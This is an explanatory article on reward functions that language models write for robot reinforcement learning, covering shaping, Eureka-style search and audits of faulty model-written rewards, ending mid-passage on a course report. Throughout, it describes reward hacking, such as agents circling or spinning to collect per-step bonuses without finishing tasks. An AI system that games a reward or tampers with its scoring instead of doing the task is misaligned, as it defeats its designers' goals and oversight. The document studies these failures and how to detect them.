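# Reward functions written by language models for robot learning: when the score rises but the task is not done

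## Reward, success and the gap between them

Reinforcement learning can train a robot by trial and error, without showing it the right movements. A short program, the reward function, gives the robot a number at each step, and training changes the robot's behaviour to increase the total. Engineers have mostly written reward functions by hand, but a language model can now write the code from a description of the task. In either case, the number is only a proxy for what the engineer wants, so the total can rise even if the robot doesn't complete the task.

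### Moving a block to a target

Researchers often test their methods on a task in which a simulated robot arm has to carry a small block from a table to a target point, either elsewhere on the table or in the air above it. *Pick And Place*, a documentation page from the Farama Foundation, a non-profit that maintains open-source simulations, gives the task's numerical details.

The state is everything at a given moment that affects what happens next, such as the positions and speeds of the arm and block. The robot receives an observation of that state, which consists of 25 numbers for the positions, rotations and velocities of the gripper and block, along with the target's coordinates. It then takes an action, which here is four numbers between −1 and 1. Three move the gripper, and the fourth opens or closes its fingers. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In practice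 it is a neural network, and the purpose of training is to improve it.

Each attempt at the task, called an episode, lasts 50 steps. The arm acts 25 times a second, so an episode takes two seconds of simulated time. The simulator then returns the arm to its starting position and picks new random positions for the block and the target.

The rewards of one episode add up to its return. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on the basic terms, defines the goal of the learner (the "agent") as maximising this sum and nothing else. Many algorithms work with a discounted version, in which later rewards count for less:

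G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.99, a reward 50 steps away keeps about 61% of its value; at 0.9 it keeps about 0.5%, so the learner has almost no reason to work towards it. Essentials of EAI Research's *key concepts*, an online teaching text, gives the usual reasons for discounting: it keeps the sum finite when a task has no end, expresses a preference for sooner rewards, and makes estimates of the return less noisy. "Return" without the word "discounted" means the undiscounted sum of rewards.

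### Why engineers keep a separate success check

The reward alone doesn't show whether the robot did the job, so the engineer writes a second piece of code, the success check, which returns yes or no. In the block task, it returns yes if the block is less than 5 cm from the target. The success rate is the share of evaluation episodes that pass this check.

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a language model invents simulated tasks and writes their code, including a reward function and a separate success check for each task. For the task "run forward", the success check only has to test whether the robot's position along one axis has passed a threshold. The reward function has to help a robot that cannot yet run, so it gives credit for forward speed and for cyclic joint movements that resemble a running gait. Those extra terms speed up learning, but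 each is also a guess about what good running looks like.

Faldor and colleagues add that the check is less open to exploitation because it has no effect on how the agent learns. Over thousands of episodes, training searches for behavior that raises the reward, not for behavior that passes the check. An error in the reward function therefore tends to matter more as training goes on, while the effect of an equal error in the check mostly stays the same.

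### Sparse and dense rewards

The block task comes with two ready-made reward functions. The sparse one gives 0 at each step when the block is within 5 cm of the target and −1 otherwise, so it is equivalent to the success check. The dense one gives the negative of the distance between the block and the target, so it rises whenever the block moves closer.

The sparse reward is hard to learn from at the start of training. An untrained policy moves the arm more or less at random, and random movements almost never grasp a block and lift it to a particular point. Training works by comparing better attempts with worse ones, but nearly every episode returns −50, so there is almost nothing to compare. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that in tasks with several stages, such as finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal, an agent exploring at random may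 likewise never receive the reward in any practical amount of training.

A dense reward removes that problem but also changes what earns a high score. Two invented episodes, both starting with the block 30 cm from its target, illustrate this change.

| Episode | Block waits | Block moves | Block held | Dense return | Sparse return | Success check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 10 steps at 30 cm | 10 steps, 18 cm away on average | 30 steps at 6 cm | −6.6 | −50 | no |
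| Late success | 25 steps at 30 cm | 10 steps, 16 cm away on average | 15 steps at 2 cm | −9.4 | about −35 | yes |

The dense reward ranks the near miss well above the late success because it penalizes every step the block spends far from the target, and in the near miss the block covers most of the distance early. The sparse reward ranks the two correctly. Bringing the block straight to the target and keeping it there still gets the highest dense reward. But a robot in training compares the attempts it actually makes, and for a long time all of them are flawed.

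Reward shaping means adding rewards for partial progress to make learning faster. Most of it is rule of thumb; Wang and colleagues give the example of a bonus of 0.2 for picking up a key. One form of shaping carries a guarantee. If Φ is any score for how promising a state is, and the added reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

then the best policy with the addition is also the best policy without it. Andrew Ng and co-authors showed this in 1999. The intuition is that each step pays for the change in the score, so the intermediate terms cancel when the steps are added up. An agent that wanders off and comes back has gained nothing by it, discounting aside. Let Φ be the negative distance to the target and ignore the discount, and the shaping reward over a whole episode is simply the distance gained. That is 0.24 for the near miss and 0.28 for the late success,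 which puts them in the right order.

Reward code has this form only if someone makes sure it does. Wang and colleagues did not impose it on the code their language model wrote, and they claim no such guarantee for that code. They note that a bonus given once for reaching a milestone cannot accumulate, though it can still change which course of action scores best. A bonus given at every step is riskier because it can make a long episode score higher than a finished task.

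### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

A proxy reward stands in for the real goal, but it may rise when the goal has not been met. For example, distance to the target is a proxy for delivery, and forward speed for running well. Proxies are unavoidable when a robot achieves the real goal too rarely to learn from it.

Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns a high reward through a flaw in the proxy, without doing what the designer meant. It doesn't require cunning. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, and a policy that parks the block 6 cm short may simply have been the highest-scoring one the robot found. A more modest term, proxy optimisation, describes what an engineer can observe from outside, which is that the proxy reward rises during training and the success rate does not rise with it. Observing this requires measuring success separately, because the reward function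 provides only the reward curve.

### The training tools

Whether a robot can learn from a reward also depends on the learning algorithm. Two algorithms and two additions to them come up repeatedly.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) runs the current policy for a while, estimates which actions led to more return than expected, and makes those actions more likely. Its objective discourages large policy changes in a single update. Wang and colleagues set the limit on these changes at 0.2, so once a good action is 1.2 times as likely as before, making it even more likely no longer improves the objective. PPO then discards the data and collects more. Because it learns only from what the current policy does, it can't learn from a sparse reward if that policy never succeeds.

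Soft actor-critic (SAC) stores past experience and reuses it many times. A network called the critic estimates the return that will follow each action, and the policy shifts towards actions with high estimates. SAC also adds a bonus for keeping the policy somewhat random, so that it continues to explore.

Hindsight experience replay can be added to a learning algorithm when the task has a movable target. Suppose the robot was meant to lift a block into the air but knocked it 10 cm to the left. The method stores a second copy of the episode, with the target changed to the place where the block ended up, and recalculates the rewards. The copy counts as a success, so the robot can learn from it even if the reward is sparse. The simulation of the block task reports the block's current position separately from the target, partly to make this relabelling easy. The method needs a learning algorithm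 that can use stored and altered data, so it works with SAC but not with PPO in its ordinary form. The robot also has to touch the block, because otherwise relabelling teaches it only that an untouched block stays where it is.

KL regularisation adds a penalty for departing from a reference policy, for instance an earlier one that already does part of the task. Training then maximises

expected return − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

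where π is the policy in training and π_ref the reference. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the two policies choose actions with the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. The weight β sets how much that matters. A large β ties the robot to the reference, faults included, and a small one only discourages wild departures, among them some of the odd behaviours that exploit a flawed reward.

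### The test tasks

The block task is called Fetch PickAndPlace, after the Fetch robot, whose seven-jointed arm it simulates. Farama Foundation's *Slide* describes a related task, Fetch Slide, in which the arm has to hit a puck so that it slides across a slippery table to a target beyond the arm's reach. The gripper stays shut throughout. Slide has the same 5 cm success check and the same sparse and dense rewards as PickAndPlace. It is harder to learn in one way, because the robot cannot correct the position of a puck that has slid out of reach, whereas in PickAndPlace the robot can keep adjusting the block until it is in place.

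The other two tasks are set in MiniGrid, a family of small puzzle worlds, and don't involve robots. MiniGrid doesn't simulate friction, and the agent can't lose its grip on an object. *BabyAI* (2018), which built its own tasks on MiniGrid, describes a square grid in which each tile holds at most one object, such as a wall, door, key or ball. The agent sees a seven-by-seven patch of tiles and chooses from seven actions, including turning, stepping forward and picking up an object.

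In DoorKey the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and walk to a green square. Farama Foundation's *Door Key* gives the reward as 0 for failure and, for success,

1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit).

An agent that finishes halfway to the limit gets 0.55, and one that finishes right at the limit gets 0.1. KeyCorridor uses the same formula. According to Farama Foundation's *Key Corridor*, the agent must find a key in another room and then pick up an object behind a locked door, and its instructions don't hint at where the key is. Wang and colleagues used the smallest available version. Both puzzles break into clear stages, and a program can tell without measurement error whether the agent holds the key. Shaping rewards are much easier to write under those conditions than for a gripper closing on a block, which is a reason for caution in applying grid-world results to robots.

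### Two failures with the same symptom

DoorKey on an 8×8 grid shows both ways a reward can fail a learner. Wang and colleagues first trained PPO agents on the built-in sparse reward alone, for 3,000 episodes and from ten different random starting points. Over the last 100 episodes, the agents succeeded 2.3% of the time. Every success earns at least 0.1 and every failure earns 0, so the reward is aligned, meaning that it ranks successful episodes above failed ones. But the agents rarely reached the goal, so they rarely received any reward to learn from. With a hand-written shaped reward, the same algorithm reached 100% success in the same number of episodes, which shows that it could solve the puzzle.

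The other failure came from a reward function that a language model wrote for the same puzzle. It gave 0.02 for every step forward. Fifty such steps add up to a full point, more than the built-in reward ever gives for solving the task, and the agent learned to walk in circles. It succeeded about 5% of the time. The learning itself went well, in that the agent found what was rewarded and did more and more of it, but the reward function gave the highest score to the wrong behaviour.

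An engineer who saw only the success rates, 2.3% and about 5%, could not tell which fault was which, but the two faults need different fixes. Further training on the forward-step reward would most likely make the agent better at walking in circles. Further training on the sparse reward might eventually work, and so might a smaller puzzle. On a 5×5 grid, with the same formula and the same 3,000 episodes, the agents succeeded 99.8% of the time. Since changing the grid size was enough to change the result, an engineer cannot tell from the reward code alone whether a reward is learnable, meaning that a given algorithm can reach success from it within its training budget.

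## How a language model writes and improves reward code

A language model can write a reward function in seconds, but finding out what a robot learns from it takes a training run. Systems that generate rewards differ in what information they give the model, how much they restrict the code it writes, and how they judge the result. Three systems from 2023 made quite different choices.

### Filling in prepared terms

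Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, gave the model the least freedom. They wrote a set of simple reward terms by hand, and GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, chose which terms to use and set their numbers. The total reward has the form

R(s, a) = −Σ wᵢ · nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ)).

Each rᵢ measures how far the robot is from a desired condition, and nᵢ turns that gap into a penalty that is smallest when the gap is zero. For a robot that should raise its body, r is the body's height minus the desired height ψ. GPT-4 supplied the desired values ψ and the weights w.

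The model wrote the reward code in two steps. The first prompt (the text that the model receives) contained a template that described robot movements in ordinary sentences, with blanks for numbers and choices. The second asked for code that turned the completed description into calls to the prepared terms. Yu and colleagues also tried leaving out the first step. When asked to open a drawer, the model then often wrote code that rewarded only the open drawer. This reward matched the goal but gave no credit for moving the hand to the handle.

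The system used model predictive control instead of reinforcement learning. A planner simulated possible action sequences a short way ahead, carried out the start of the best one and then planned again. A user could see the effect of a reward almost at once and ask for a correction. On 17 simulated tasks, nine for a four-legged robot and eight for an arm with a dexterous hand, the system solved 90%, against 50% for a baseline in which the model combined ready-made skills. However, engineers had to write a new template for each type of robot, and the model could use only the reward terms that someone had prepared.

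### Free-form code

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao et al., 2023) had the model write the whole reward function. The prompt gave a short Python outline of the simulation, listing the robot's parts, the objects and the type of each variable. It also included helper functions, such as ones for computing distances, and in some runs one worked example from a similar task. GPT-4 returned free-form code for a dense reward, which could score different things at different stages of a task.

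The system then ran the code and sent any error message back to the model, repeating this until the code ran. This cut the error rate from 10% to nearly zero. The step catches mistakes such as mismatched arrays, but not loopholes in the reward, because code with a loophole still runs without errors.

On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, policies trained on the generated rewards performed about as well as those trained on expert-written rewards, or better. If anything, the comparison favoured the expert rewards, because Xie and colleagues tuned the training settings for them and reused those settings for the generated ones. They also moved policies from the simulator to a real Franka arm, which picked up and stacked cubes. So a single-shot reward, used as the model first wrote it, can be good enough.

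The model's first drafts did not reliably solve the simulated stacking task, in which the arm has to reach a cube, grasp it, place it on another cube and let go, leaving it still. A person then watched a video of the trained robot and described what had gone wrong, and the model rewrote the code. Two rounds of feedback raised the success rate from zero to almost 100% when the model had seen a worked example before its first draft. Without the example, the first draft was weaker and feedback helped less.

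### Eureka's search

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, put a program in the place of the person watching the video. GPT-4 received a short task description and the source code of the simulation, which a script had trimmed to the part that computes the observations. It had to return the total reward together with a list of its components, such as a term for distance and a term for speed. The search then went as follows:

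1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions from the same prompt, independently of one another.
2. PPO trains one policy with each function that runs.
3. A separate program computes a task score, F, for each trained policy.
4. The search keeps the function whose policy has the highest F and drops the rest.
5. GPT-4 receives the winning code and a summary of its training run, and writes 16 new versions.

Ma and colleagues ran five independent searches per task, each with five rounds of 16 candidates, so a task could take up to 5 × 5 × 16 = 400 training runs. Writing 16 candidates at a time also makes it likely that at least one will run. If half of all candidates crashed, all 16 would crash only about once in 65,000 rounds. In the first round of every task, at least one candidate ran.

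F came with the benchmark tasks. For the cabinet task it is 1 if the drawer has moved past a set point and 0 otherwise. For a running robot it is the distance gained, and for a hand that turns an object it is the number of consecutive target orientations reached. In symbols, the search looks for

R* = arg max F(A(R)),

where A(R) is the policy that training produces from reward R. F depends on how the trained robot behaves, and not on the reward code or the return.

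The summary in step 5 gives the value of each component at about ten points in training, along with F and the episode lengths. From F alone, GPT-4 could tell that a reward was poor but not which part to change. In a printed example, where a simulated humanoid was learning to run, the reward's speed component climbed from about 1 to over 200 while its posture component stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 concluded that posture had little influence, rescaled both components and added a penalty for effort. F rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

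### A reward for turning an object

The same paper contains a complete example for the simulated hand. The first version of the reward has a single component. The simulator stores an orientation as four numbers. The code multiplies each of the object's four numbers by the matching number for the target and adds up the products, which gives 1 when the numbers match. With m for that sum, the reward at each step is

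e^(−20d), where d = |m − 1| / 2.

The reward is 1 at the target, about 0.37 when the object is 52 degrees off, and less than 0.01 at 120 degrees. The reward is dense, but it gives the hand little guidance until the object is roughly in position.

It can also give almost no reward when the hand holds the object exactly on target, because reversing the signs of all four numbers describes the same orientation but changes m from 1 to −1.

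Training still worked, and the number of consecutive targets reached rose from 0 to about 9 (logged as a success rate, although it is a count). The rotation component reached about 0.3 by the second of ten snapshots and then hardly changed, probably because the simulator sets a new target as soon as the hand reaches the current one. A more skilful hand therefore reaches more targets without spending a larger share of its time near one. An engineer who saw only the reward curve would have thought that learning had stopped early.

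Eureka's standard instructions warn that a component that barely changes is one the algorithm cannot optimise, and suggest rescaling, rewriting or dropping it. GPT-4 instead judged the rotation component mostly adequate and added a penalty for fast spinning. The penalty is zero up to a speed of 5 and e^(−10(speed − 5)) above it, which gives these values:

| Speed of the object | Penalty |
|---|---|
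| 5.0 | 0 |
| 5.01 | 0.90 |
| 5.1 | 0.37 |
| 5.5 | 0.007 |
| 6.0 | 0.00005 |

This is the opposite of the purpose stated in GPT-4's output, because the penalty is largest just above the threshold and nearly disappears as the object spins faster. F still rose from 9.29 to 10.43. Some of that gain may be luck, since each candidate had only one training run and the search kept the best of up to 16. The high F shows that the trained hand turned the object well, but not that each line of the code does what its name suggests.

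### What the search achieved

For the final comparison, Ma and colleagues trained five new policies with each chosen reward and five with the human-written reward that came with the task. They report that Eureka's rewards outperformed the human ones on 83% of 29 tasks. That figure seems to include ties, because Eureka's rewards matched or beat the human ones on all nine tasks in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other, which is 24 of 29, or 83%.

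They also report an average normalised improvement of 52%. The score behind it is

(Eureka − Sparse) / |Human − Sparse|,

where each name stands for the F that a policy reached with that reward. A score of 1 means that the generated reward improved on the sparse reward by as much as the human one did. A few tasks produced extreme values (one reward for opening the cabinet scored almost 12), so the authors limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging.

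The same score, F, was used both to select the rewards and to grade them. The experts arrived at the human rewards by trial and error, whereas the search could use F to choose among up to 400 candidates. The 83% therefore describes the whole search procedure, not how well GPT-4 writes a reward on its first attempt. On both benchmarks, the first-round rewards were on average worse than the human ones, even after the search had picked the best of each batch.

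Two variants of the system help explain the later gains. When GPT-4 received F but no component summary, the average normalised score on the nine-task benchmark fell by 28.6%, with larger losses on tasks with more complex robots. The other variant, in which GPT-4 wrote 32 first drafts and no revisions, did worse than two rounds of 16. Both variants still used F to choose the best reward function, so neither measures how much that selection contributes.

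### Selection by an outside score

The argument for selection is based mostly on how the search works. PPO will reinforce any loophole the agent finds, but the outer search then compares the trained policies by F. A reward that is easy to earn without success produces a high return and a low F, so it ranks below any candidate whose policy does the task. For example, the search would have discarded the DoorKey reward for stepping forward from any batch with a better candidate, even if nobody had noticed that the agent was walking in circles.

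The search also drops rewards that are correct but too hard to learn from, because they lead to a low F. It does this without identifying which fault a reward has. A single-shot reward isn't filtered this way, so its faults show up only after the full training run, if at all.

The filter can still let bad rewards through. The search keeps the best of 16 even when all 16 are bad, and if they all score zero, it has no basis for choosing between them. It tests each reward with one algorithm and a fixed amount of training, so it can miss a loophole that takes longer to find. Searching through hundreds of candidates also makes mistakes in F more serious, because the search favours whatever scores well on F, including behaviour that F wrongly counts as success.

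F also may not have been fully separate from the reward. *Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025) says that the original Eureka added a fixed success bonus to whatever reward the model wrote. If so, every candidate also rewarded the robot directly for doing the task, and flawed code such as the rotation reward may have worked partly for that reason.

### What the search costs and needs

Each of the five searches took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors, so one task could occupy the machine for most of a week. Even that speed required an unusually fast simulator. Li, Tan and Wang (2026) say in *Beyond Scripted Search* that for control tasks in robotics and similar fields, one training run takes hours and a full search takes hundreds of hours. Hundreds of training runs on a physical robot would be impractical, so the search has to run in simulation, and the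 finished policy then has to work on a real robot.

Someone also has to supply F, the function that scores how well a policy does the task. Ma and colleagues could take F from the benchmarks, but an engineer with a new task has to write it, which is usually easier than writing a dense reward. For goals that are hard to score, such as a natural way of running, Ma and colleagues had people describe what they wanted instead. F must also separate weak candidates from one another. Eureka averages F over many simulated copies of the task, so a policy that succeeds occasionally scores higher than one that never does.

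### Later systems

Field and colleagues applied Eureka's loop to a four-fingered robot hand with touch sensors. The hand had to hold an object clear of its palm and rotate it about one of three axes, with the palm facing up or down. F was the number of small rotations completed. The simulation had over 70 variables, compared with about ten in Eureka's examples. With Eureka's original prompt, none of the five language models tested produced a reward that solved the task.

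Listing the name and type of every variable in the prompt helped, as did letting the model decide how large the success bonus and the penalty for ending an episode early should be relative to the other terms. With both changes, the solve rate (how often the task score exceeded 1) ranged from 10% for Llama 3.1 to 84% for GPT-4o. Most of these rates are low for a loop that gets several rounds of feedback, and the authors call the frequent failures a bottleneck.

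They also had to limit computation during the search. Each search tried four candidate rewards per round for five rounds, and each candidate trained for 150 million simulation steps, compared with 8 billion for the final policy. Choosing a reward after about 2% of the final training assumes that early results predict later ones. A reward that produces slow early progress may be rejected, and the search will miss a loophole that the policy finds only later in training.

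For the real hand, the authors trained a second policy to imitate the first using only touch and the hand's own joint readings, then tested it on ten household objects. The best policy from a generated reward averaged 1.37 full rotations per attempt, compared with 0.99 for the policy from a carefully tuned human reward. The policy from the generated reward did better in four of the six combinations of axis and palm direction. This is good evidence that such rewards can work on hardware, but it comes from one task on one hand.

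Work from 2026 has mostly tried to make better use of each training run. *MLREF* (2026), which reuses parts of earlier rewards, still compares methods using Eureka's budget of 80 training runs per search. *RF-Agent* (2026) keeps earlier candidates in a search tree so that the model can return to one that wasn't the best of its round. Even so, Li, Tan and Wang found that in a tree search with 128 candidates on a door-closing task, the code and training records of 79% of the candidates never appeared in a later prompt.

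ARBO gives a language-model agent the full record of past training runs as files. The agent decides what to read and writes the next batch of reward functions. It cannot run the program that trains and scores candidates or change the recorded scores. These restrictions keep writing reward functions separate from scoring them, a separation that was simply part of the procedure in Eureka. With the same number of training runs, ARBO's mean success rate on ten two-handed manipulation tasks was 29.9% higher than the average of the methods it was compared with.

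Another approach is to check what the model writes before training. In *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), the model writes the observations and the rules for ending an episode as well as the reward, with a check after each stage. Such checks can prevent a wasted training run, but they can't show what the robot will learn because they happen before training.

*Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes RoboForge, a system in which the agent that writes the reward also decides whether the robot has succeeded, instead of relying on a fixed score. The agent, based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, designs a reward and a reference movement for the robot to imitate. It trains a policy, inspects the resulting behaviour and revises the movement, the reward or both. It can train at most three times per task, and if it uses all three, the system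 returns the last policy without a further review.

In a study with 19 tasks, 57 participants gave RoboForge's behaviours an average rating of 3.97, compared with 2.10 for a method modelled on Eureka that revised only the reward. Most of the difference seems to come from having a movement to imitate, since a version that never revised its reference movement scored 3.60. The participants saw only the finished policies, so they did not help choose which rewards to keep.

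## How a robot earns reward without completing the task

With a single-shot reward, no search weeds out faulty code, so the engineer has to find any fault by reading the code or watching the robot. Wang and colleagues examined single-shot rewards that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, wrote for MiniGrid puzzles, and repeatedly found two kinds of fault. In the first, which they call reward flooding, a bonus at every step outweighs the reward for finishing. In the second, the code misuses the environment's variables or action numbers. They also saw a few rewards with bonuses too small to guide the agent, but found these hard to tell apart from failures in training itself. Their audit describes the faults but doesn't measure how often they occur.

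On the 8×8 DoorKey puzzle, an agent's success rate depended far more on the draft of the reward code than on the random starting point for training. Wang and colleagues trained agents on one model-written reward from ten random starting points, and the success rates had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. When they kept the starting point fixed and trained on ten different drafts, the standard deviation was 47.5 points. Success rates can only range from 0 to 100%, so a standard deviation that large means that with most drafts, the agent either solved the puzzle nearly every time or failed nearly every time.

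A reward drafted by a language model can also lead to fewer successes than the environment's built-in reward. In LavaGap, a small grid where the agent has to go through a gap in a strip of lava, agents succeeded 64.4% of the time with the built-in sparse reward and 38.2% with rewards that Haiku wrote.

### A bonus at every step

The DoorKey reward that paid 0.02 for every step forward, and left the agent walking in circles, is the clearest case of flooding. Adding up the payments shows why. The agents trained with a discount factor of 0.99, so an agent that collected the bonus at every step for ever would have a discounted return of

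0.02 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2.0.

*Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) gives 640 steps as the limit for a DoorKey episode on the 8×8 grid. But the late steps add almost nothing after discounting, so the discounted sum over 640 steps is still 1.997.

Suppose the agent solves the puzzle at step 30. The Farama Foundation's formula gives a built-in reward of 1 − 0.9 × 30/640, or 0.96, which discounting reduces to 0.72. If all 30 steps were forward, the bonuses would add another 0.52. The total is about 1.2, well below 2.0.

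Both totals are too generous, because turning earns no bonus, and neither does picking up the key or opening the door. An agent walking in circles has to turn, so the size of the circle matters:

| Behaviour | Share of steps that go forward | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|
| Forward at every step (upper limit) | 100% | 2.0 |
| Walking round a rectangle three tiles by six | 78% | 1.6 |
| Walking round a square two tiles by two | 50% | 1.0 |
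| Solving the puzzle in 30 steps, 20 of them forward | 67% | 1.1 |

The smallest circle earns slightly less than a solution, and the larger one earns much more because reaching the goal ends the episode. An agent next to the green square can step onto it and collect slightly less than one point, or walk away and keep collecting bonuses worth up to two. The undiscounted return, which an engineer would usually plot, exaggerates the difference further, since it could reach 12.8 for 640 steps forward, compared with about 1.4 for the 30-step solution.

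With a smaller bonus of 0.005 per step, endless walking would earn at most 0.5, and solving the puzzle would again be the best policy. That may still not be enough, because an agent early in training hasn't discovered the goal. With the built-in reward alone, agents reached the goal in about one episode in 43. In all the other episodes, the walking bonus would be the only reward the agent received, and PPO would reinforce walking.

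Another of Haiku's drafts for the same puzzle has this weakness. It gave a reward of 0.2 once for picking up the key, 0.25 once for opening the door, and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. The per-step reward seems to have stopped when the door opened. An agent that kept the key and left the door shut could therefore collect up to 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1.0 in discounted reward. Opening the door gave 0.25, plus nearly 1 more if the agent then walked to the goal, so opening the door was the better choice for an agent that knew where the goal was. For an agent that had never reached the goal, opening the door meant giving up a reward of up to 1.0 for one of 0.25.

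In a short training run of 500 episodes with this reward, the agent succeeded 29% of the time, far more often than agents with the sparse reward did in 3,000 episodes. A reward can therefore be useful overall even if it contains a per-step bonus, and an engineer who sees the success rate rise may not look for the bonus.

### Taking the profit out of loops

Engineers were making this mistake long before language models wrote reward code. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, describes a simulated bicycle from 1998. Its designers rewarded the learner for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The bicycle went in circles, earning reward on the half of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and losing none on the other half.

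The remedy is to charge for the way back. In lecture slides on the subject, Brown University (2024) gives the condition for the case without discounting: the shaping payments around any closed loop must add up to zero. The form of shaping that carries a guarantee, F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), is known as potential-based shaping, and it meets this condition. In a loop through three states, the payments are

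(Φ₂ − Φ₁) + (Φ₃ − Φ₂) + (Φ₁ − Φ₃) = 0.

With discounting, the terms in the middle still cancel. Over an episode of T steps, the shaping payments come to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

where s₀ is the first state and s_T the last. If the code also sets Φ to zero at the end of the episode, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The agent can't change where it starts, so no behaviour can raise this amount. The shaping tells the agent sooner whether it is making progress, but it leaves the ranking of complete policies as it was.

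In DoorKey, if Φ is 0 while the agent has no key and 0.5 once it has one, picking up the key earns 0.99 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.495. Every further step with the key gives 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.005, whereas Haiku's draft gave +0.01. If the agent takes the key and then does nothing, it gradually loses the whole 0.495.

A negative Φ rewards a robot for waiting. If Φ is minus the distance to the target in meters, for example, a robot that waits 30 cm away earns 0.99 × (−0.3) + 0.3 = 0.003 at every step. These small rewards cancel out by the end of the episode, but a learner that looks only a short way ahead may still favor waiting. Adding a constant to Φ so that it never falls below zero turns the reward for waiting into a small penalty.

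Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, also proved a converse of the guarantee, that for any other form of shaping, there is some task in which adding it changes the best policy. Other bonuses may still be harmless, but someone has to check each one against the task, as with the sums for the forward steps above.

Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the best policy, but not to help a robot find it faster. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares it with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and reports only a marginal gain in learning speed, but the potential-based terms tolerated changes of scale much better. That could be useful in model-written code, because the language model has to guess how large each term should be.

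The model-written rewards in these studies mostly lack the potential-based form. A typical line of code rewards being in a good state, such as holding the key or having an object close to its target orientation. To reward the change in Φ instead, the code has to store the previous value of Φ. Wang and colleagues gave each reward function a small data store that lasted for the whole episode and could have held that value. In the draft described above, Haiku used the store to record which one-time bonuses had already been given. Wang and colleagues add that the generated rewards leave out the discount factor and may contain other terms that don't fit the formula, such as penalties for standing still.

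A robot arm's reward could have the same flaw as the bicycle's. For two simulated reaching tasks, Wang and colleagues gave the reward function short messages about what had just happened, including "moved closer". If a reward gave a bonus for each "moved closer" message and no penalty for moving away, the arm could earn the bonus repeatedly by moving back and forth. They don't report that this happened, and a reward based on the change in distance instead would avoid the problem.

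### Misread variables and action numbers

A reward function can also reward something its writer didn't intend when its code doesn't match how the simulation works. In MiniGrid, each action is a number from 0 to 6. Actions 0 and 1 turn the agent left and right, 2 moves it forward, 3 picks up an object and 5 opens a door. Haiku sometimes used the wrong numbers. Wang and colleagues later added a warning to their prompt that these numbers aren't directions of travel.

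Suppose a reward function is meant to give 0.02 for moving but checks whether the action is 1, and so rewards turning right instead. The agent can then earn the full 2.0 by spinning on the spot. Spinning earns more than walking in circles because every step is rewarded.

Haiku also wrote code that looked up information the environment didn't provide. These functions are in Python, where a program can look up a field by name and use a default value if the field is missing. Haiku's printed DoorKey draft reads the environment's messages this way. If a function looks up "has_key" with "no" as the default, and the environment has no such field, the lookup always returns "no" and the agent never gets the bonus for the key. The agent then trains on the sparse reward alone, so its success rate would probably be close to the 2.3% that agents reached without shaping, and the engineer might conclude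 that the puzzle was too hard.

Wang and colleagues ran every function on dummy inputs before training and asked the model to try again if one crashed, but a function that checks for the wrong action or a missing field still runs normally. The rotation reward that GPT-4 wrote for the simulated hand had a similar fault. It treated two equivalent descriptions of the same orientation as if they were far apart.

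A fuller description of the environment helped. Wang and colleagues wrote a second prompt that listed all seven actions, pointed out that actions 0 and 1 are rotations, explained what each layer of the observation encodes, and named every field the code could rely on. They tried this prompt with Haiku and two larger models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on DoorKey and KeyCorridor. In every case, the first and final reward functions passed an automated check for undocumented fields and invalid action numbers.

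The result is limited by what an automated check can detect. Such a check can reject the number 9 because no action has that number, but it would accept 1 in a line meant to reward walking, even though 1 stands for a different action. The tested functions therefore had no missing-field errors left, but they could still have contained valid action numbers with the wrong meaning.

Haiku's first drafts for DoorKey also improved with the new prompt, from an average success rate of 58.3% to 79.2%. But the prompt included advice against repeated bonuses as well as a description of the environment, so the gain can't be credited to the description alone. Some of it may be due to chance, since there were only ten drafts per prompt and they differed widely.

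This kind of error is easier to make in robot simulations. A grid world has a few fields with obvious meanings, whereas the simulated hand with touch sensors had over 70 variables. A position might be relative to the room or to the palm, and code that confuses the two will still run. Even the list of names and types that helped Field and colleagues may not show what a position is relative to.

### Paying almost as much for a near miss

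A reward function can measure the right quantity and still give the robot too little reward for closing the last few centimetres. *Physics-Blind Reward Hacking*, a course report by Stanford University students Zichen Yuan and Sophia Huang, gives an example. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write a reward in a single attempt for each of two simulated tasks, Fetch PickAndPlace and Fetch Slide. They compared these with rewards the model had refined in a loop like Eureka's, and also tried several other ways of preventing bad behaviour.

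Yuan and Huang trained each policy with soft actor-critic and hindsight experience replay for up to 500,000 steps (10,000 episodes), then tested it on 100 episodes. They don't say how many times they repeated each training run, so each result may come from a single run. The report has not been peer reviewed. Its footer is dated 2025 and it cites a paper from July 2025, so it was finished no earlier than that July.

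For PickAndPlace, GPT-4o wrote a reward with a bonus for completion. With d for the distance between the block and the target in metres, the reward at each step is

1 if d < 0.05, and −d otherwise.

For Slide, it wrote

−d − 0.01‖a‖,

where ‖a‖ is the size of the action. The second term discourages violent movements. Nothing in this reward changes when the puck crosses the 5 cm line that counts as success.

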